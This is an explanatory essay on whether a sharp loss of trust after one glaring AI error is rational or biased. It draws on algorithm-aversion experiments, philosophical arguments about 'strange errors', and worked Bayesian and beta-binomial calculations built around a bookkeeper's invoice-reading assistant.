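# Is a heavy loss of trust after a glaring AI error rational or biased?

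## The dispute over lost trust, and the ideas needed to judge it

Users often lose much of their trust in an AI system after one glaring mistake, even when it has worked well for a long time. Psychologists, economists and philosophers disagree about whether this reaction is rational. Some think it is, because a mistake that no competent system would make is evidence of a flaw that the system's earlier successes didn't reveal. Others think users give one memorable failure too much weight against a long record that nobody remembers in detail.

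A bookkeeper uses an AI assistant to read the totals off invoices. She has checked 200 of its readings against the originals, and all were right. The next invoice is a clean scan with a total of $480 in large type at the foot of the page, which even a child could read, but the assistant returns $48,000. She had been about to stop checking, and now she doubts every total the assistant has given her. Is her loss of trust reasonable?

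Public arguments about AI errors tend to split the same way. Early in 2026, a Mastodon user told four chatbots that he wanted to wash his car at a car wash 50 meters away and asked whether he should walk or drive. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) recounts that all four told him to walk, which would have left the car at home. IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* describes skeptics who took the answer as proof that the systems are not intelligent, and defenders who blamed the question for being unclear. Neither reaction relies on a count of how often the same chatbots get comparable questions right.

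### The error as a sign of hidden unreliability

The philosopher Paul Humphreys gives the sharpest version of the first view. He argues that an algorithm's reliability depends on the quality of its errors as well as their number. One radical and egregious error can oblige us to stop calling an algorithm reliable, even if it hardly changes the success rate. He calls such cases "statistically insignificant but serious errors". *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) sets out the roughly common-sense position he attacks, that an algorithm is reliable if a high proportion of its outputs are accurate.

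Rathkopf and Heinrichs (2023) retell his thought experiment in *Learning to Live with Strange Error*. A man named Roger labels photographs of cubes. He is nearly always right, but when he is wrong, he calls the cube something like a hippopotamus. If he had called it a cardboard box, we would not be troubled. Calling it a hippopotamus makes us wonder whether he ever knew what a cube was, and so it changes how we interpret all his earlier correct answers. The bookkeeper can reason in the same way. She took the 200 correct totals as evidence that the assistant finds the total and reads it, but perhaps it was doing something else all along that happened to give the same answers.

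Gary Marcus, in *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models* (2025), makes this argument about language models in general. In one of his examples, ChatGPT correctly explained in detail that a queen cannot jump over a knight, but made that illegal move in an actual game. Marcus infers that the system has no world model, meaning an internal representation of the board that it updates after every move. He argues that its decent opening play is consistent with this, because openings fill the training data and a system could reproduce them without any grasp of the game. Developers have since replaced the models in his examples, but the form of his argument does not depend on them. One would expect the successes whether or not a system understands chess, but the illegal move only if it does not.

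*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation of why 200 successes should count for so little. We can test whether a person understands a concept with a handful of questions because people misunderstand things in few and orderly ways. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a short test will catch the mistake. A good exam has questions chosen so that no person who misunderstands the concept would answer them all correctly. If an AI system can misunderstand in ways that no human does, it can pass the exam and still lack the concept.

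Mancoridis and colleagues also note a limit to their argument. A system that scores 95 percent on a random sample of questions should score about 95 percent on another sample from the same source, whether or not it understands anything. So the bookkeeper's record still predicts performance on more invoices of the kind she checked. The argument casts doubt only on using that record to predict performance on other kinds of invoice, or on other jobs she had hoped to hand over.

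### The error as a memorable exception

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) gave the opposing view its best-known name in *Algorithm Aversion*. Algorithm aversion means avoiding an algorithm after seeing it err, even when it outperforms the alternative. In their subtitle, they write that people do this "erroneously", since someone who leaves the more accurate forecaster for a less accurate one because of a mistake will end up with more mistakes.

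A large part of this case depends on the base rate, which is how often the system makes errors across all comparable tasks, including errors nobody noticed. The bookkeeper has seen one error in 201 invoices, about half a percent, but the invoice with the error is the only one she can picture. If she judges how common errors are by how easily an example comes to mind (psychologists call this availability), she will neglect the base rate and her estimate will be far too high.

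If trust should depend on the success rate, a bizarre error is not enough to justify losing trust. Rathkopf and Heinrichs, who do not accept this view, illustrate it with an oncologist who is right in 950 cases out of 1,000 and a medical AI that is right in 990. When the two disagree about a patient, anyone who holds this view must side with the AI, however strange its ten mistakes look. Durán describes forensic experts who reason similarly about a face-matching algorithm. They accepted from the start that it would occasionally pick out the wrong person, so when it does, they learn nothing they had not already allowed for. Durán sets out to defend this kind of position, though he grants that Humphreys has raised a serious problem for it.

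It is also unclear what counts as an "elementary" error for an AI. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) argue in *Human Learning about AI* that people judge what should be easy for a machine by what is easy for humans, and so treat a failure on a humanly easy task as highly informative about the whole system. For an AI, such a failure need not be that informative. Reading a plainly printed number is trivial for the bookkeeper because she has human eyesight and schooling, which the assistant lacks. In an interview for MIT IDE's *New Research Highlights the Psychology and Policy of AI and Algorithms*, Raux says that this habit leads people to "overreact to both hard successes and easy mistakes". If he is right, it may explain both the bookkeeper's earlier confidence and her present alarm.

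### Bayes' rule and the ideal observer

Both views are claims about how much an observation should change a belief, and probability theory has a rule for that. Suppose for simplicity that the bookkeeper's assistant is one of two types: a sound one, which misreads one in 10,000 plainly printed totals, or a flawed one, which misreads one in 200.

The prior is the probability that she gives to a hypothesis before the new observation comes in. Say that, with the 200 correct readings behind her, she puts the chance of a flaw at 2 percent. As odds, that is 1 to 49. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the observation is under one hypothesis than under the other. Here the observation is a misreading of a plainly printed total, so the ratio is 1/200 divided by 1/10,000, which is 50. Bayes' rule in its odds form then reads:

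odds after the observation = odds before the observation × likelihood ratio

After this one invoice, the odds that the assistant is sound are 50 to 49, so her confidence in it has fallen from near-certainty to just over 50 percent.

The prior in this calculation already includes the 200 successes. A flawed assistant of this type gets through 200 invoices without a slip about 37 percent of the time, and a sound one about 98 percent of the time. Someone who began with a 5 percent suspicion of a flaw would therefore have come down to about 2 percent after the 200 checks. The suspicion would not fall further because a flaw this rare often produces no errors in 200 tries.

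The same numbers also partly support the other camp. Before the error, the bookkeeper should have expected about 2 misreadings in the next 10,000 invoices. After it, she should expect about 26, which is thirteen times as many. The assistant is therefore much less reliable than she thought, but still very reliable, because it is right more than 99.7 percent of the time.

The result depends heavily on the inputs. If the prior stays at 2 percent but sound assistants make this sort of slip once in 400 invoices, the likelihood ratio falls to 2, and the probability of a flaw rises only to about 4 percent. At a ratio of one, the error should not change her belief in a flaw, however absurd it was. The formula has no separate term for vividness, which matters only if flawed systems produce absurd-seeming errors more often than sound ones do. Whether they do is an empirical question for each system.

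A reasoner who updates in this way from stated assumptions is called an ideal observer. It is a calculation that can be compared with a person's change of mind. The name may promise too much, because the calculation does not include the truth about whether the assistant is flawed, and poor assumptions will produce poor conclusions. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) uses Bayes' rule as the standard of comparison for the beliefs of people working with an AI.

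### What has to be settled first

Whether a heavy loss of trust after a glaring AI error is rational or biased therefore depends on three things: what the person believed about the system beforehand, how the system's errors are related to one another, and how much harm another error would do.

How far trust should fall after an error depends on the level and firmness of the prior. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) builds its Bayesian benchmark from a starting estimate of the AI's accuracy and a number expressing how many earlier observations that estimate is worth. Someone whose estimate is worth five observations should revise it much more after a failure than someone whose estimate is worth twenty. Where the paper has to assume this number, it uses ten, then repeats the analysis with five and twenty because the "correct" reaction depends on the choice. A prior can also be mistaken. Reich,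 Kaju and Maglio (2022) find that people avoid algorithmic advice partly because they assume, often wrongly, that algorithms cannot learn from mistakes. A person who believes this may reason validly from an error to the conclusion that it will recur, and telling her to calm down about the error would not correct her false premise.

How much one error implies about the next task depends on whether the same cause could affect both. Building on a remark by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, Durán distinguishes errors of computation, errors from an unsuitable method, and errors from a changed environment. The bookkeeper's $48,000 could be any of these. If it was a passing glitch in processing one file, it has little bearing on tomorrow's invoices. If the assistant has a poor method for locating decimal points, every invoice is suspect, including the 200 that came out right. If a supplier has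 just changed its template, only that supplier's invoices are suspect.

Durán's account of the Ariane 5 rocket shows that a good record can be badly misleading when conditions change. The rocket's guidance software had worked on the earlier Ariane 4 and in all testing on the new rocket. About 37 seconds into the first flight, the value for horizontal velocity grew too large to store in 16 bits, and the rocket veered off course and destroyed itself. The engineers had reused modules from the slower Ariane 4 without adequately checking them against the new rocket's flight path. This single failure was decisive evidence of a fault, however many times the software had worked on Ariane 4.

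By contrast, a wrong answer to the car wash question may be weak evidence about the same product in another setting. Chris Hay, an IBM scientist, said in an IBM interview that the models failing the question were typically small or had their extended "thinking" mode switched off. Rathkopf and Heinrichs would add that with machine learning we often don't know enough to tell which case we are in. They use the term "strange error" for failures that nobody could have been expected to anticipate, and such errors are their reason for not giving an AI's success rate the same weight as a human expert's.

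The harm an error does should affect how the bookkeeper uses the assistant, not how accurate she believes it is. Suppose she expects it to make 26 misreadings in 10,000. If each one leads to a phone call from a puzzled supplier, she can live with that. If each one sends $48,000 out of the firm's account, she should keep checking its work or stop using it, even if she thinks it no less accurate than before. In *Human Trust in AI*, a survey of economic experiments, Irlenbusch (2026) similarly suggests that experts may be rational to hold back from using a system they do not control when they must answer for its mistakes.

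Humphreys' argument, as Durán and Rathkopf and Heinrichs present it, seems to use "serious" both for errors that suggest a fault in the system and for errors that do great harm. Roger's hippopotamus is serious because it is bizarre, while a wrong match in a criminal investigation is serious because an innocent person may go to prison. Of the two, only bizarreness can be evidence that something is wrong inside the system. An algorithm that confuses two men who look alike has made a terrible but quite unsurprising mistake. That may be a good reason to keep it out of court, but it is a poor reason to revise one's estimate of how often it errs.

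### What "bias" means here

Research on judgment uses "biased" more narrowly than ordinary speech does, to mean departing systematically from a stated benchmark. The size of a reaction is therefore not enough to show whether it is biased. Under the first set of assumptions above, a bookkeeper who goes from 2 percent to 50 percent matches the ideal observer, while one who goes from 2 percent to 20 percent has under-reacted, even though her adjustment looks large. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* describes errors in both directions: conservatism, which means moving less than Bayes' rule requires, and over-reaction, in which people give too much weight to salient or recent information.

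Much of the dispute over algorithm aversion comes from benchmarks that differ or go unstated. *Understanding Algorithm Aversion* describes people who turn away from an AI after its errors as "quite rationally updating" their view of its competence relative to a human's. Dietvorst and colleagues, who raised the question, call this behavior erroneous for two reasons. First, people avoid the algorithm even after watching it outperform a human forecaster, which is hard to defend if they only want accuracy. Second, people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who makes the same mistake. This second reason holds only if the mistake is equally strong evidence in both cases. If a given mistake indicates a deeper fault more often in a machine than in a person, the faster loss of confidence would be correct.

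## Deciding what was lost: belief, reliance or stated trust

When the bookkeeper says she no longer trusts the assistant, she may mean that she would now rate it 4 out of 10 instead of 9, that she expects more misreadings than before, or that she has gone back to typing in the totals herself. Researchers have measured lost trust in all three ways, and each requires a different standard for judging the loss.

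A trust rating has no correct value, so if she lowers hers to 4 out of 10, nobody can show that she should have stopped at 6. We can only compare ratings, for instance by asking whether she would mark down a human clerk as far for the same error. We can check an estimated error rate, though. If she expected 2 misreadings in 10,000 before the error and expects 500 after it, we can compare that rise with the one Bayes' rule gives from her own starting assumptions (in the earlier example, a rise to about 26). We can also check a decision to stop using the assistant against its payoffs, meaning what she gains or loses by that decision compared with her best alternative.

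She can get one of these right and another wrong. She may estimate the AI's error rate accurately and still hand the work to a clerk who makes more mistakes. Or her estimate may be far too high, but she is still sensible to stop using the AI because of the harm another error would do.

### What the founding experiments measured

Dietvorst and colleagues are known for concluding that people "erroneously" avoid algorithms, but their experiments also recorded ratings, estimates and choices. In the first of five studies, 361 people in a laboratory at the Wharton School acted as admissions officers. They used real application data, such as test scores and interview quality, to forecast how students had ranked in their MBA class. A statistical model made forecasts from the same data.

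One group forecast the results of 15 students and, after each forecast, saw it alongside the model's forecast and the true result. A second group saw only the model's forecasts and the true results, a third saw only their own forecasts and the true results, and a control group skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for all of the next ten students, at $1 for each forecast within 5 percentiles of the true result.

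Betting on the model would have earned participants $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for betting on themselves. The model's lead was much larger in two further studies, run online, in which participants ranked US states by number of airline passengers. They missed by about 8 places on average, and the model missed by about 4. In all four studies that varied what people saw, those who had watched the model were less likely to bet on it. Of the people who watched both forecasters, 83 percent saw the model do better. Even they bet on it less often than people who had never seen it perform, although the difference was not statistically significant in the smaller airline study.

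Reich and colleagues point out that the control groups, who had not seen the model err, preferred it to the human. A general dislike of algorithms therefore cannot explain the result.

The word "erroneously" fairly describes the bets if participants wanted only the bonus. Betting on themselves cost them 40 cents out of $1.78 in the first study and about 20 cents out of 49 in the larger airline study. A participant in the MBA task could argue that 15 noisy rounds were hardly enough to reveal the model's small lead, since it missed by 23 percentiles on average and the humans by 27. That argument is much weaker in the airline task, where the humans' error was nearly double the model's.

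It is much less clear that people's beliefs moved too far. The table compares the control group's estimates of the model's performance with those of people who watched only the model, and with its actual performance. The actual figures in the first two rows follow from the bonuses. At $1 a hit, $1.78 over ten forecasts means a hit rate of about 18 percent.

| What participants estimated about the model | Control group | Watched the model | Actual |
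|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts within 5 percentiles, first MBA study | 47% | 28% | 18% |
| Forecasts within 5 percentiles, last MBA study | 53% | 38% | 18% |
| States ranked exactly right, out of 50, larger airline study | 30 | 15 | 6 |
| Average miss in places, larger airline study | 5.1 | 5.8 | 4.3 |

In the first three rows, people who watched the model had lower expectations than the control group, and these were closer to the truth, though still too high. Anyone who expects a hit rate of 47 percent and then sees about 3 hits in 15 should become more pessimistic. Watching went with estimates further from the truth only in the last row, where the difference was small. People who watched both the model and themselves were more pessimistic, at 6.5 places.

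These comparisons cannot replace a Bayesian test. Dietvorst and colleagues did not ask how firmly people held their starting expectations, and later experimenters had to compute the Bayesian benchmark. Dietvorst's team also asked about beliefs only after the bets, so some answers may justify bets people had already made. Trust ratings were also lower among people who had watched the model, at 2.49 against 3.04 on a five-point scale in the first study, but we cannot tell whether that difference was too large.

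People bet against the model even though their beliefs about it were mostly too generous. In the first study, those who watched only the model put its hit rate at 28 percent and their own at 33 percent, so betting on themselves was consistent with their estimates. Their mistake was mainly to overestimate themselves. They had received no feedback on their own forecasts, of which only about 14 percent would have hit.

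That explanation does not work for people who watched both. They rated the model higher, at 37 percent to 32, yet across the studies people who had seen the model perform mostly bet on the human. In Dietvorst and colleagues' larger airline study, some participants thought the model would make more perfect forecasts than they would. Among them, 63 percent of those who had not seen the model perform bet on it, compared with 55 percent of those who had. Seeing the model perform seems to have changed their choices more than their stated beliefs can explain.

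These experiments also didn't include a mistake like the bookkeeper's $48,000. Participants saw a series of ordinary misses from a forecaster that nobody could expect to be exact. *People Avoid Algorithms (and Other People) After Seeing Them Make Blatant Mistakes*, by Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman, is closer to her case. It defines a mistake as blatant if even people with little expertise confidently recognize it. In two of its four experiments, one with a predictive model and one with a language model, blatant mistakes deterred people more than mistakes that were equally wrong but harder to spot. In the same two experiments, people avoided another person after a blatant mistake much as they avoided an algorithm. This is evidence about reliance, so it doesn't show whether the participants' estimates were wrong.

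### The same error from a human

The last finding fits poorly with the claim that people forgive humans more readily than machines. *Understanding Algorithm Aversion*, a study from MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, tests that claim by varying the size of the error. In the 2022 version's two experiments, people chose between an AI and a human forecaster in a statistical prediction task. Aversion to the AI disappeared as the AI's error became smaller or the human's became larger. The later version adds the most direct test, in which participants who learned that both forecasters had made the same previous error did not abandon the AI.

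The study also found that people turned away from the AI when its error was larger than the error they expected from a human. They were not put off when it only did worse than they had expected of it. So the bookkeeper could be badly disappointed in her assistant and still keep it if she thought a clerk would do worse.

The researchers' phrase "rationally updating" fits the direction of these choices, since someone who wants accurate forecasts should lean toward the forecaster with the smaller error. But the choices don't show whether people lean by the right amount. One previous error from each side is little evidence, and a person with good reason to think that models usually beat people should often stay with the model even after it has done somewhat worse once. To find out whether participants overreacted, we would need their estimates of each forecaster's accuracy before and after the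 feedback, as well as their preferences.

Whether a decision is made once or repeatedly seems to matter too. Lin's *Revisiting the Cause of Algorithm Aversion* analyzes 221,000 insulin dosing decisions by patients who could follow an algorithm or their own judgment. Patients reduced their use of the algorithm after its mistakes by less than they increased it after their own, the reverse of what Dietvorst and colleagues would predict. A laboratory experiment reproduced both patterns, with the asymmetry favoring humans in one-shot decisions and the algorithm in repeated ones. The bookkeeper may therefore react differently when she decides invoice by invoice than when she decides once whether to renew the subscription.

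Other experiments suggest that algorithm aversion is less general than its name implies. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Algorithm aversion is too often presented as though it were non-compensatory*, argue that superior accuracy can outweigh people's reluctance. They cite medical experiments by Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge in which patients embraced an AI that was better than a human provider. Antoniou (2025) reviews the wider literature in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* and reports consistent aversion in early studies and mixed or null results in later ones, with some studies finding that people prefer algorithms.

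### Choosing against one's own estimate

A person can believe the machine is more accurate and still choose the human without contradiction if she cares about something besides average accuracy. *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains Because They Have Diminishing Sensitivity to Forecasting Error* (Dietvorst and Bharti, 2020) argues from nine studies with 4,820 participants that each additional unit of error bothers people less than the one before. For example, going from a perfect forecast to a miss of 2 would feel worse than going from a miss of 10 to a miss of 12.

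A made-up example shows how this can favor the worse forecaster. Suppose an algorithm always misses by 4, while a human is exactly right half the time and misses by 10 the other half, for an average miss of 5. If annoyance equals the square root of the miss, the algorithm causes 2 units of annoyance every time and the human about 1.6 on average. Someone who reacts to errors this way will pick the human, who is less accurate on average but sometimes exactly right.

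Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?* describes a study in which people became more likely to use their own forecasts as researchers made outcomes less predictable, even though the algorithm always followed the best possible strategy. They did so even when they recognized that the algorithm was better on average. In another study that Chicago Booth describes, people stuck with human forecasts they believed to be inferior after learning that the algorithm usually missed their performance goal.

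The earlier experiments fit this explanation poorly. In 2015, Dietvorst and colleagues rejected the idea that people chose humans for a better chance of perfection, because participants in every condition thought the algorithm was more likely to be perfect. The desire for a perfect answer may drive choices in only some tasks.

Diminishing sensitivity means that each extra dollar of error matters less than the last. It predicts a sharp reaction to a first error, which is what the bookkeeper has just seen after 200 flawless readings. That reaction may be sensible in her job, because a total that is wrong by even one dollar will not reconcile. But diminishing sensitivity does not explain overreaction to the size of a single large error, since it implies that an error of $47,520 should bother her far less than 47,520 times as much as an error of one dollar.

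Plain dislike of using a machine is another possible reason. Antoniou models an evaluator who accepts a piece of work when

expected quality, given the evidence and the source ≥ distaste for that source

An evaluator can turn down an algorithm because she thinks it is less able or because she dislikes using it. Better information about the algorithm's quality should reduce the first kind of aversion but not the second. In Antoniou's experiment, participants judged answers to economic questions that they believed came from either human economists or chatbots, and they did not favor the humans. This is evidence against a standing dislike of machines, but it offers little evidence about trust lost after an error, because no participant first watched a chatbot fail.

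People may also have to think about how their choice looks. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (Weitzner, 2024) models fully rational workers who override a better algorithm to protect their reputations. Their employer loses accuracy, but the workers are not making a mistake given their own goals. Whether a loss of reliance is an error therefore depends on whose payoff counts and what it includes. The bonus in the Wharton experiments made the payoff fairly easy to define, but it is harder to define in an office where the bookkeeper will take the blame for the assistant's next misreading.

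### Measuring reliance by what it costs

Researchers often call reliance appropriate when a person accepts the AI's correct recommendations and rejects its incorrect ones. By that definition, the bookkeeper relied inappropriately whenever she accepted a wrong reading, even if it had had a 99.7 percent chance of being right. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object that this definition confuses forming accurate beliefs about the AI with deciding well on the information available. It also counts all mistakes equally, whether the AI was slightly or vastly more likely than the person to be right.

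They start from cases in which the human's own answer differs from the AI's, since otherwise there is nothing to choose between. The reliance level is the probability of following the AI in those cases:

reliance level = Pr(person follows the AI | the AI and the human disagree)

They then compare the person's average payoff with what a rational decision-maker could earn from the same two recommendations. The baseline is the payoff from always following the AI or always following the human, whichever is better. The benchmark is the payoff from choosing the better recommendation case by case, using all the available information. Between the benchmark and the person's actual payoff they place a third figure, the best payoff anyone could get while following the AI exactly as often as this person does. That splits the person's shortfall into two parts:

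reliance loss = (benchmark − best payoff at the person's reliance level) ÷ (benchmark − baseline)

discrimination loss = (best payoff at the person's reliance level − actual payoff) ÷ (benchmark − baseline)

Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too seldom. Discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases.

Suppose the assistant and a clerk disagree on 100 invoices. The assistant is right on 80 and the clerk on the other 20, and an ideal reasoner could see from the scans which to follow each time. Always following the assistant gives 80 correct totals (the baseline), and choosing perfectly gives 100 (the benchmark). After the $48,000 error, the bookkeeper follows the assistant on only 50 invoices. Even if she picked the best 50, she would get 70 right, because she would side with the clerk on 30 invoices that the assistant had read correctly. If she gets 60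 right, she has lost 30 correct totals by relying on the assistant too little and 10 by choosing the wrong cases in which to follow it. Dividing each loss by the gap of 20 between benchmark and baseline gives a reliance loss of 1.5 and a discrimination loss of 0.5.

A colleague might follow the assistant on 80 of the invoices, as many as the ideal reasoner would, but often choose the wrong ones and get 70 right. His reliance loss would be zero and his discrimination loss 1.5. Persuading the bookkeeper that the assistant is generally reliable could help her a good deal, but it wouldn't help the colleague, because he needs a way to tell good readings from bad ones.

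Distinguishing discrimination loss from reliance loss does not separate false beliefs from bad choices. If the bookkeeper greatly overestimates the assistant's error rate, she will follow it too rarely, and her false belief will appear as reliance loss. To separate belief from choice, researchers still have to ask people for their estimates.

Guo and colleagues reanalyzed three published experiments, and separating how often people followed the AI from when they followed it changed the explanation for the losses in one of them. In that experiment, Bansal and colleagues had given people AI help with multiple-choice questions from a law school admission test and suspected that explanations made them rely on the AI too much. People did follow the AI more often than was ideal, but this hurt their performance very little. Most of their loss came from misjudging which of its answers to accept.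 In an experiment by Lai and Tan on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even a rational decision-maker with access to the AI would have gained little by also consulting the participants.

The third experiment, by Fogliato and colleagues, asked people for both the probability that a defendant would be re-arrested and a yes-or-no prediction. Guo and colleagues found that people did better at giving probabilities than at making yes-or-no predictions, and that no fixed rule connected the two. The bookkeeper's estimate of the assistant's error rate therefore cannot be inferred from how she uses it, or the reverse. Judging her reaction would require her estimates of misreadings per 10,000 from before and after the error, and a record of whose reading she used when she and the assistant disagreed.

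## How much one error should change an estimated error rate

The earlier calculation of how much the $48,000 error should change the bookkeeper's trust in her assistant assumed that the assistant was either sound or flawed. A simpler ideal observer assumes that the assistant has a fixed but unknown error rate and estimates it by counting successes and failures. Statisticians call this a beta-binomial model.

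### Learning an error rate by counting

Let θ stand for the assistant's true error rate. If every invoice has the same chance of error, whatever happened on the others, the probability of a given run of s correct readings and f errors is

θ^f × (1 − θ)^s

The observer also needs a prior, which here means a weight for every possible value of θ before the first check. A beta distribution is convenient because it has the same form (the symbol ∝ means "is proportional to"):

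prior weight of θ ∝ θ^(a − 1) × (1 − θ)^(b − 1)

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the probability of the observations, so the exponents add up:

new weight of θ ∝ θ^(a + f − 1) × (1 − θ)^(b + s − 1)

This is another beta distribution, with a + f in place of a and b + s in place of b. The average of a beta distribution is its first number divided by the sum of both, so

expected error rate = (a + f) ÷ (a + b + f + s)

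The prior therefore has the same effect as if the bookkeeper had seen *a* errors and *b* correct readings before she started checking. The expected error rate is also the probability she should assign to an error on the next invoice.

If she has no idea how good the assistant is, she can set a and b to 1, a uniform prior that makes every error rate from 0 to 100 percent equally likely. After 200 correct readings, her expected error rate is 1/202, or about 0.50 percent. The misreading should raise it to 2/203, or about 0.99 percent. If the next 201 readings are all correct, it falls to 2/404, or about 0.50 percent again.

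Both figures are well above the 2 and 26 misreadings in the earlier example, because there she assumed that even a flawed assistant misreads only one plain total in 200. A uniform prior treats all error rates as equally likely at first, so very high rates raise the estimate until the evidence rules them out.

The ideal observer's estimate of the error rate doubles, but the assistant still looks about 99 percent accurate. The error also shouldn't have astonished her. With a uniform prior and 200 correct readings, the probability of no errors in the next k invoices is 201/(201 + k), so she should have given even odds to at least one error in the next 201. Before the misreading, she could only be 95 percent sure that the error rate was below about 1.5 percent. Afterwards, that limit rises to about 2.3 percent.

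*Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (2020) uses beta distributions to predict how much people will say they trust a robot after each task it completes.

### Why a failure should move her further than a success

Let m be the bookkeeper's estimate of the assistant's accuracy, and let n be the number of observations behind it, including the imaginary ones in the prior. One more observation changes the estimate by these amounts:

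rise after a success = (mn + 1)/(n + 1) − m = (1 − m)/(n + 1)

fall after a failure = m − mn/(n + 1) = m/(n + 1)

Dividing the fall by the rise gives

fall ÷ rise = m ÷ (1 − m)

If the bookkeeper thinks the assistant is right half the time, a failure and a success should change her estimate of its accuracy by the same amount. If her estimate is 80 percent, a failure should change it 4 times as much as a success, and at 95 percent, 19 times as much. Her estimate before the error was 201/202, so the misreading should have lowered it 201 times as much as one more correct reading would have raised it.

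The ratio doesn't depend on the beta distribution. Before she sees the next invoice, the average of the estimates she might hold afterwards, weighted by how probable each one is, must equal the estimate she holds now. If it were lower, she would already have reason to lower her estimate. She expects a success with probability m and a failure with probability 1 − m, so

m × rise = (1 − m) × fall

This rearranges to the same ratio, and it holds for any ideal observer estimating a constant error rate, whatever the prior. When success is very likely, each success can raise the estimated success rate only slightly, and the rare failure has to lower it a lot for the expected new estimate to equal the current one.

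*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) cites several earlier studies in which failures of automated systems changed people's trust more than successes did, and it predicts the same for its own experiment. Anyone who believes a system is right more than half the time should show this pattern, so it is not in itself evidence of a negativity bias. Evidence of that bias would be an estimate of accuracy that falls after a failure by more than m/(1 − m) times as much as it rises after a success, where m is the person's estimate beforehand. For someone who starts at 95 percent, that ratio is 19, so a person who moves only ten times as far after a failure is giving it too little weight relative to a success.

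The same ratio gives the number of successes needed to cancel a failure. If the estimated accuracy is 95 percent, it takes 19 correct answers in a row to restore the estimate after an error, and for the bookkeeper it takes 201. People often say that trust is slow to build and quick to lose, and a belief about a fairly reliable system should change in that way.

### How the prior sets the size of the drop

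The ratio compares the effect of a failure with that of a success, but it doesn't determine how far either should move her estimate. The fall after a failure is m/(n + 1), which shrinks as the number of observations behind the estimate grows. The table shows the bookkeeper's expected error rate under four priors. In three of them, she expected a 1 percent error rate before she checked anything (perhaps from the maker's advertising), but with a different degree of confidence in each.

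| What she believed before checking | After 200 correct readings | After the misreading | Correct readings needed to get back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every error rate equally likely | 0.50% | 0.99% | 201 |
| 1%, worth 10 observations | 0.05% | 0.52% | 2,099 |
| 1%, worth 100 observations | 0.33% | 0.66% | 299 |
| 1%, worth 1,000 observations | 0.83% | 0.92% | 119 |

The doubling in the first row depends on how firmly she held her initial estimate of 1 percent. If she held it loosely, the 200 successes would have persuaded her that errors were extremely rare, and one misreading should then multiply her estimate by eleven. If she held it very firmly, the misreading should raise her estimate by only a tenth.

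The final estimates differ much less than the multiples do, and all four are below 1 percent. If the bookkeeper now expects 5 percent of readings to be wrong, her estimate is higher than any in the table. With a uniform prior and one error, 5 percent would be right if she had seen only 37 correct readings. She has seen 200, so on this model she is acting as if she had forgotten most of them.

### What the count assumes

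A count of successes and failures gives a trustworthy error rate only under four conditions, which Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, takes from traditional software engineering. The observations must be independent, they must come from the mix of tasks the user will have, the system must stay the same, and whoever judges the outputs must recognize every failure. The bookkeeper's 200 checks may fail to meet any of these conditions.

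Zhao warns that when outcomes depend on one another, 2,000 observations can contain far less information than 2,000 independent trials. Suppose, as an extreme case, that the bookkeeper's 200 invoices came from ten suppliers, and that the assistant reads each supplier's template either always correctly or always wrongly. She has tested only ten templates, and the other 190 readings added no information. With a uniform prior, the chance that the assistant misreads an eleventh supplier's template is 1/12, or about 8 percent. If the $48,000 came from that eleventh supplier, the chance for a twelfth rises to 2/13, or about 15 percent. She could still rely on the assistant for the first ten suppliers.

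The mix of tasks matters just as much. Zhao reports that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 90.9 percent on one set of reading-comprehension questions and 55.2 percent on another. If nine-tenths of a user's work resembles the first set and the rest resembles the second, the user should expect about 87 percent accuracy. With the proportions reversed, the user should expect about 59 percent. Small differences in presentation can matter too. Sclar and colleagues, whom Zhao cites, found that reformatting a prompt without changing its meaning could alter the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, an older model, by up to 76 percentage points. If the bookkeeper checked mostly clean scans, her record is therefore weak evidence of how accurate the AI will be on photographs of crumpled receipts.

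How someone came across the error also matters. Software engineers distinguish testing that looks for faults from testing that estimates how often a system will fail in normal use, and Zhao argues that the two support different conclusions. In a study of nine large IBM software products, Adams found that about a third of the observed faults would each surface only about once in 5,000 years of use. A person who tries hundreds of trick questions on a chatbot and publishes the one it fails has shown that it has a fault, but not how often it fails in normal use. The bookkeeper came across the error in her ordinary work, so she can count it at full weight.

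Unnoticed errors distort the estimate in the other direction. Suppose she skimmed the 200 invoices and would have caught only half of any misreadings. Then 0.50 and 0.99 percent are her estimates of how often she will notice an error, and her estimates of how often the assistant makes one should be twice as high, at about 1.0 percent before the misreading and 2.0 percent after it. If she would have caught only one misreading in five, they should be about 2.5 and 4.9 percent. This is a realistic worry because glaring errors are the easiest to catch. She could hardly miss $48,000 for a $480 invoice, but she might well have missed $430. Zhao cites experiments by Zhou and colleagues in which people overlooked some of a language model's wrong answers, particularly on difficult questions.

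A vivid error may also make her check more carefully. If she caught half of the misreadings before and catches all of them now, she will find twice as many per thousand invoices even if the assistant's error rate hasn't changed. The assistant will then seem to her to have gotten worse since the $48,000 error.

### When the system may have changed

The beta-binomial observer gives the first invoice and the two-hundredth equal weight when predicting how the assistant will handle tomorrow's invoice. That is reasonable only if the assistant is still the same system. If its maker may have altered it, its results on recent invoices should count for more than its results on old ones.

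A crude way to allow for this is to give older evidence less weight. Suppose each reading loses 2 percent of its weight with every new one. The 200 correct readings then count as about 49. With a uniform prior, the bookkeeper's expected error rate is about 2.0 percent before the misreading and about 3.9 percent after it. She learns less from a long record, but she finds out sooner if something has gone wrong.

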